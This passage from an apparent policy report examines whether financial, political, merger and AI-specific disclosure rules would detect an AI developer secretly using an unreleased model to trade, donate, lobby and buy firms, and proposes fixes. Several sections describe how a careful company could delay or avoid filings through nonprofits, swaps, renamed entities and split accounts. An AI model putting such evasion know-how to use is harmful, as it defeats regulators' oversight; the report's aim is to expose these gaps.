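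Seven member states had asked the Commission to examine Microsoft's deal with Inflection. They withdrew their requests after the ruling, and the Commission dropped the matter. It still said the deal amounted to a merger, because Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's market position. The British and EU authorities therefore agreed that the deal was a merger, but only the British one could decide whether it was harmful.

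The ruling left other routes open, including referral by a member state that has the power to review the deal itself. Italy used its power to call in smaller deals when it referred Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli AI software company, and the Commission approved it in December 2024.

The EU's Digital Markets Act also requires a few very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to tell the Commission about planned acquisitions of digital businesses, whatever the turnover. The Commission later publishes a list of these acquisitions, which is closer to a public record of small technology deals than anything in US law. But the rule would cover the example company only if the Commission had designated it as a gatekeeper.

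### The example company's two deals

The company's $120 million purchase is $13.9 million below the US threshold, so it needs no filing if that is the whole price. But suppose the deal also gives the founders a year's free use of the company's unreleased system in their next venture. That access counts as part of the price, so if it is worth more than $13.9 million, the deal passes the threshold and whether the firms have to file depends on their size. The access has no market price, just as when a political campaign borrows the model, so the company would have to estimate its value in good faith and would have an obvious reason to estimate low.

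The $2 billion licence-and-hire deal is well above $535.5 million, so if it counted as an acquisition, the company would have to file whatever the size of the two firms. Under the present rules it probably doesn't count, as long as the other firm can really keep using and licensing its technology. If the contract said "non-exclusive" but a side letter stopped the other firm from licensing its technology to anyone else, the company would be taking the same kind of risk as Edwards.

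If the company did file, officials would learn its name, the price and something about both businesses before the deal closed. But they might learn nothing about the unreleased system from the old form. A $2 billion payment for a small team would look like many other AI deals, and rivals without a secret lead have paid more.

### Growth that needs no acquisition

Suppose instead that the medical-software firm refuses to sell. The company has its system write a competing product, launches it within two months and charges half the firm's price. As hospitals switch, the firm's best engineers apply for jobs at the company, which hires them one at a time.

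The company has acquired no shares or assets from its rival, so it has nothing to file under the HSR Act, and a longer form wouldn't change that. US antitrust law doesn't generally forbid this kind of success. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court distinguished unlawful monopolies from growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Officials could still act if the company used unlawful tactics, such as selling below cost to drive the rival out and then raising prices, but they would have to learn about those tactics from customers or competitors.

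A year later the firm is insolvent, and its creditors offer the company the remaining code and customer contracts for $15 million. Buying them would be an acquisition, but the price is about a ninth of the threshold, so the company wouldn't need to file.

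## Putting the filings together: timing, ownership and false alarms

Most of the example company's actions in January 2027 would leave some record, but the records would appear in different places and at very different times. Someone who could read them all together might notice that one AI developer had started trading, lobbying, donating and buying firms in the same month.

### One timeline for all the company's acts

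These dates assume the company starts everything on 4 January, gives its $50 million to a super PAC that files monthly, and has at least one employee who counts as a lobbyist.

| Act | First confidential record | First public record naming the company |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | None | Mid-February 2027 (registration), then 20 April (first report) |
| $50 million gift | None | 20 February 2027 |
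| Share trading | 5 January 2027, in the CAT | 14 February 2028, on Form 13F |
| 4.9% stake | 5 January 2027, in the CAT | 14 February 2028, if the company still holds it at the end of 2027 |
| Swaps on a further 6% | Within days, in a swap data repository | None |
| $120 million purchase | None | None |
| $2 billion licence-and-hire deal | None | None |

Regulators could see the first trades within two days, and the public could see the company's name after about six weeks. By 20 February, a newspaper could report that a private AI developer was lobbying Congress and had given $50 million to a super PAC. Coming after the 2026 midterms, the story would be about the fight over AI regulation.

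If a more careful company gave money through a nonprofit and kept every employee below the 20% lobbying threshold, its first public record would be the Form 13F, 406 days after its first trade. If it also held futures and swaps instead of shares, it wouldn't have to file a Form 13F.

How much a delay matters depends on what the company can do in the meantime. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average (cited in Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). With the same gain, the example company's staff could do about six months' work in the 47 days before the gift became public, and nearly four and a half years' work in the 406 days before the Form 13F.

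Those figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because output per person isn't the same as progress in AI. Anthropic concluded that AI hadn't yet doubled the speed of its progress. At less than double speed, the 406 days would contain at most a little over two years of ordinary progress, which is still a long lead.

### Why no office sees the whole

Anyone can combine the public records, and journalists and watchdog groups do. The confidential ones are harder to combine because they are held by several different bodies. The SEC and FINRA have records of share trades, the CFTC has records of futures trades, and the FTC and the Justice Department have any merger filings. The IRS hasn't collected the names of donors to 501(c)(4) nonprofits since 2020.

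The law also limits what these offices may tell each other. In 1985 two federal appeals courts held that the HSR Act's confidentiality rule stops the FTC from showing premerger filings even to state attorneys general. CAT data may be used only for regulatory work, which presumably rules out using it to help the FEC understand a donor. The SEC can share evidence with prosecutors and other agencies, but someone has to suspect a problem first.

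These limits exist for good reasons. If every agency could search all the records, an official could look up a political opponent's trades and donations together. Companies would also be less candid in merger filings if they expected other departments to read them.

Even an official with access to all the records would struggle to match them, because they have no common company identifier. The CAT and the SEC's large-trader register each have their own codes. Swap reports generally use the legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for companies that take part in financial markets. FEC reports give only the donor's name and address.

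Suppose the company trades as Lakeview Trading LLC, donates as Lakeview Inc. and lobbies under its own name. Form 13H would let the SEC connect the trading firm to its parent, but nothing in the donation or lobbying records would connect Lakeview Inc. to the company.

### The register of company owners

A register of beneficial owners could help connect those names, and the United States briefly had one. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the US Treasury, which people owned or controlled them. The requirement took effect in January 2024. It covered about 32 million companies, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* by Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues.

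On 26 March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners. About 20,000 foreign companies, or 0.06% of the original number, still had to report, but they no longer had to name their American owners. A final rule made the exemptions permanent in August 2026.

FinCEN also plans to delete the information it has already collected on American companies and owners. CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law* reports that US companies had filed about 15 million reports. National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* says the deletion should happen by February 2027, so it could come within weeks of the example company's first trade.

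Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026 to overturn the exemptions and stop the deletion, and their case was still pending in late November. Two county prosecutors have since filed a similar suit. The Act remains law because the Supreme Court declined on 5 October to review a ruling that upheld it, as Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026) explains. A later administration could therefore restore the reports without a new law.

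New York has its own ownership law, but it won't fill the gap because a veto in December 2025 limited it to non-US limited liability companies, according to Morgan Lewis' *Governor’s Veto Limits NY LLC Transparency Act to Non-US LLCs* (2026).

The Treasury says that the exemptions will save small businesses billions of dollars a year and that collecting everyone's data indiscriminately wouldn't give the police highly valuable information. The prosecutors reply that nobody knows in advance which companies will matter, and that without the register, investigators have to subpoena one bank after another. The Treasury's argument is strong for a family restaurant but much weaker for a three-day-old company about to give millions of dollars to a super PAC.

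The full register would still have had limited use against the example company. It was confidential and mainly for law enforcement. It also exempted operating companies with more than 20 full-time US employees and more than $5 million in US sales, along with their wholly owned subsidiaries, so the company's trading arm would probably have been exempt. A shell company that a lawyer or employee held for the company would not have been exempt, so the register would have been most useful against disguised donations and purchases.

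### How many innocent firms a test would flag

Even if an office managed to collect and link all the records, it would need a test for deciding which companies to investigate. The office might flag any firm whose trading profits and political spending both rose sharply in the same quarter.

Invented numbers can illustrate how such a test might perform. Suppose one of 2,000 large firms is exploiting an unreleased lead. The test catches an offender 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of the other firms.

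The test would wrongly flag about 20 firms (1% of 1,999). The chance that a flagged firm is the offender is therefore 0.9 / (0.9 + 20), or about 4%. Investigators would have to examine about 21 companies, nearly all of them flagged only because they had an unusual quarter.

A second test would help a lot if it were equally accurate and independent of the first. The office would investigate only firms that failed both. It would catch the offender 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and the expected number of false alarms would fall to 0.2 (1,999 × 0.01 × 0.01). A firm that failed both tests would be the offender about 80% of the time.

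In practice, the tests probably wouldn't be independent. A firm that has a very good year has more money for acquisitions, so an innocent firm that fails a test based on profits is more likely than others to fail one based on deals. If 30% of the 20 innocent firms that failed the first test also failed the second, six false alarms would remain, and the chance that a flagged firm was the offender would be about 12%.

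Assuming a 90% catch rate is also optimistic, because a company careful enough to divide its trades among sixteen accounts would probably hide its donations too. If the catch rate were 15%, as Patel and Putniņš estimated for insider trading, a firm flagged by the first test alone would be the offender less than 1% of the time.

A flag would be more reliable if the office started from a shorter list of companies. Perhaps ten companies in the world could have a large unreleased lead. If one of them were the offender and the office applied only the first test, a flagged company would be the offender about 91% of the time. That figure is too optimistic, because AI developers raise and spend enormous sums for ordinary reasons. But even if the test wrongly flagged 30% of the innocent developers, the figure would be 25%, about six times what it was when the office tested 2,000 firms. To use the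 shorter list, the office would need to know which companies develop the most advanced AI and which other companies they own.

### People who might know the cause

A good test could show that a developer was making unusual amounts of money, but not why. An employee who had used the system might know the reason.

The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. If the company's trading made $800 million in a year and the SEC recovered all of it, an engineer who reported the scheme could receive between $80 million and $240 million.

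That offer depends on a violation, so there would be no case and no award if the company traded lawfully on its own forecasts. The engineer might also face a lawsuit for revealing a trade secret, because federal law protects confidential disclosures to officials only if they are made to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

According to Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, the whistleblower protections in California's AI law apply to employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would qualify, but a trader at the subsidiary probably wouldn't. New York's law has no equivalent protections. Kwon and Casper still think insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations, though an insider has to recognise the problem and accept the risk to their career.

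Auditors would see the trading profits, but probably not until early 2028, when they checked the 2027 accounts. A listed company's auditor must report suspected illegal acts to management and the board, and the SEC must be told of serious ones if the board does nothing. The example company isn't listed, and this duty doesn't cover profits that are merely surprising.

Banks have to report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, but consistent winning alone doesn't make a client suspicious. When a company opens an account, the bank must also ask who owns it. That requirement survived the changes to the ownership register, but Bisanz and colleagues report that FinCEN must by law revise it. Randall (2026) reports in *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* that financial advisers already face wider gaps in the data they use to check clients.

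The company's trading counterparties might be the first to notice that it keeps making money on its trades. A dealer that trades with the company for its own account loses money whenever prices keep moving the company's way, so it would probably notice. It might then quote the company worse prices or try to copy its trades, but it would have little reason to call a regulator. A bank that hedges its swaps has little reason to care whether the company wins. As with Archegos, each firm would see only its own dealings with the company, and counterparties on an exchange usually wouldn't know who they were trading with.

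### What AI developers must report about internal models

Two state laws require developers to report on models they use internally. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, three days before the example company starts trading.

Both apply to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Most of their duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer that kept its best system off the market might not earn enough to qualify at first. Even if trading gains counted as revenue, gains made in 2027 would not count toward the threshold until 2028.

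Every three months, these large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. In New York, the summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. If the example company qualifies, the office could receive its first summary from the company by around April 2027. The office may pass the summary to other government bodies, presumably including the SEC.

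But the summary probably wouldn't mention trading. The New York State Legislature's text defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a model escaping control, or a model carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

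Those crimes include theft by false pretence, so a model that defrauded investors on its own might qualify. But a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage. If the system lawfully took customers from a listed competitor until the competitor's shares were worthless, the company would not have to report it.

New York's registration requirement may be more useful. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer must file a statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed, which gives investigators a shorter list to start from. A private developer must also name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. But the statement doesn't have to list the companies the developer owns, and an investigator would need that list to find the developer's trading arm. The penalty for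 not filing is $1,000 a day.

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses in these laws.

- **Unclear coverage.** Developers must explain how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word.
- **Fixed dates.** A company might assess a model in January and modify it every day in February. By March its abilities could be quite different, and the company decides which changes are large enough to disclose.
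- **Unverified claims.** The states receive summaries instead of the underlying test results, and have no independent way to check them.

A federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Energy Department request a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know which developer to ask. The bill's main sanction is a ban on releasing models that don't comply, which wouldn't deter a company that had no plans to release one.

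The EU's AI Act covers putting an AI system into service "for own use". Kwon and Casper think this probably includes internal systems used in the EU, but no one has tested that interpretation. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must write detailed reports on a model's abilities when they place it on the market. For a purely internal system, regulators would mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. An American developer that used its system only in the United States might not have to report anything to EU regulators.

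Charnock and colleagues propose a fuller report, at least every 90 days and sooner if a developer's internal use changes significantly. Developers would publish a summary and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators. They would say which tasks their internal models perform, who has access to them, and how much of the computing used to run models goes to internal ones. They would also describe how their internal models' abilities differ from those of the models on sale, which would directly reveal an unreleased lead if the description were honest.

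The proposal is mainly about AI research, so a developer could answer every question without mentioning that it used the model to trade. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a false report leaves a written record. That seems too optimistic about a company that could make $800 million a year from a secret.

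Outside testing would be a better check, and it is already possible when companies cooperate. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each let METR, which evaluates AI models, examine their most capable internal models.

### Possible repairs

Any new federal rule would face the same cost-benefit objection that defeated the expanded premerger form. Nobody has publicly documented a company exploiting an unreleased lead in the way the example company does, so an agency would have to justify the rule by citing a hypothetical harm. This gives regulators a reason to start with inexpensive fixes to existing rules.

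The easiest change would probably be to add a question to the state reports asking whether the developer uses an unreleased model for trading, political campaigns or acquisitions. This is an inference from Charnock and colleagues' list of internal uses, not their proposal. Answering would take a developer little effort, and a confidential answer wouldn't reveal how the model works. But the company could lie, and the maximum penalty under the RAISE Act is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Kwon and Casper mention fines scaled to revenue and personal liability for executives as alternatives, without endorsing either.

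A common company identifier would make it easier to match filings. A 2022 law required nine federal financial regulators to adopt shared data standards, and in 2024 they proposed the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) as the common code for companies. The proposal doesn't cover lobbying, donation or premerger filings, so extending the LEI to them is this report's suggestion. An LEI usually costs less than $100 a year, which is trivial for a large company. Privacy is a more serious objection, because linked records make political snooping easier. Limiting the code to companies and excluding individual donors would address much of that concern.

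The states suing FinCEN want the full ownership register back. National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* suggests that a future administration could instead adopt narrower reporting for particular kinds of company. One version, again an inference, would cover only companies that give more than $100,000 to a super PAC or hold very large swap positions. It would exempt nearly all small businesses, which would address most of the Treasury's argument about cost.

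For swaps, the SEC could revive the proposal it published in 2021 and later withdrew, but keep the reports confidential so that competitors couldn't copy investors' positions. Confidential reports would add less, because regulators can already see individual swaps in the repositories. Their main benefit would be to show the total of an investor's swaps across all its banks in a single report.

The most direct fix would be to require AI developers to notify the SEC whenever they start trading with a model that outsiders can't use. No one appears to have published a proposal for this. The developer would have to file within, for example, ten days, naming the model and the company that trades with it. The rule would also have to cover lending the model to an outside fund, or developers could avoid filing by finding a partner. To protect trade secrets, the notice would leave out the model's methods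 and trades, and the SEC would keep it confidential.

Such a rule would be hard to write. Developers nearly always have an unreleased model, and if they filed a notice for every small update, the notices would be useless. The rule could apply only to models that clearly beat the developer's best product on agreed tests, but developers would then argue about the tests. They could also fairly ask why they must report their private models when hedge funds don't have to report theirs. Applying the rule to any trader whose model was trained with more than a set amount of computing would treat developers and hedge funds alike.

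A dishonest company might not file, but failing to file would violate securities law even if the trades themselves were lawful. The SEC could then charge the company for not filing, and if the penalties passed $1 million, an engineer who reported the company could claim an award.
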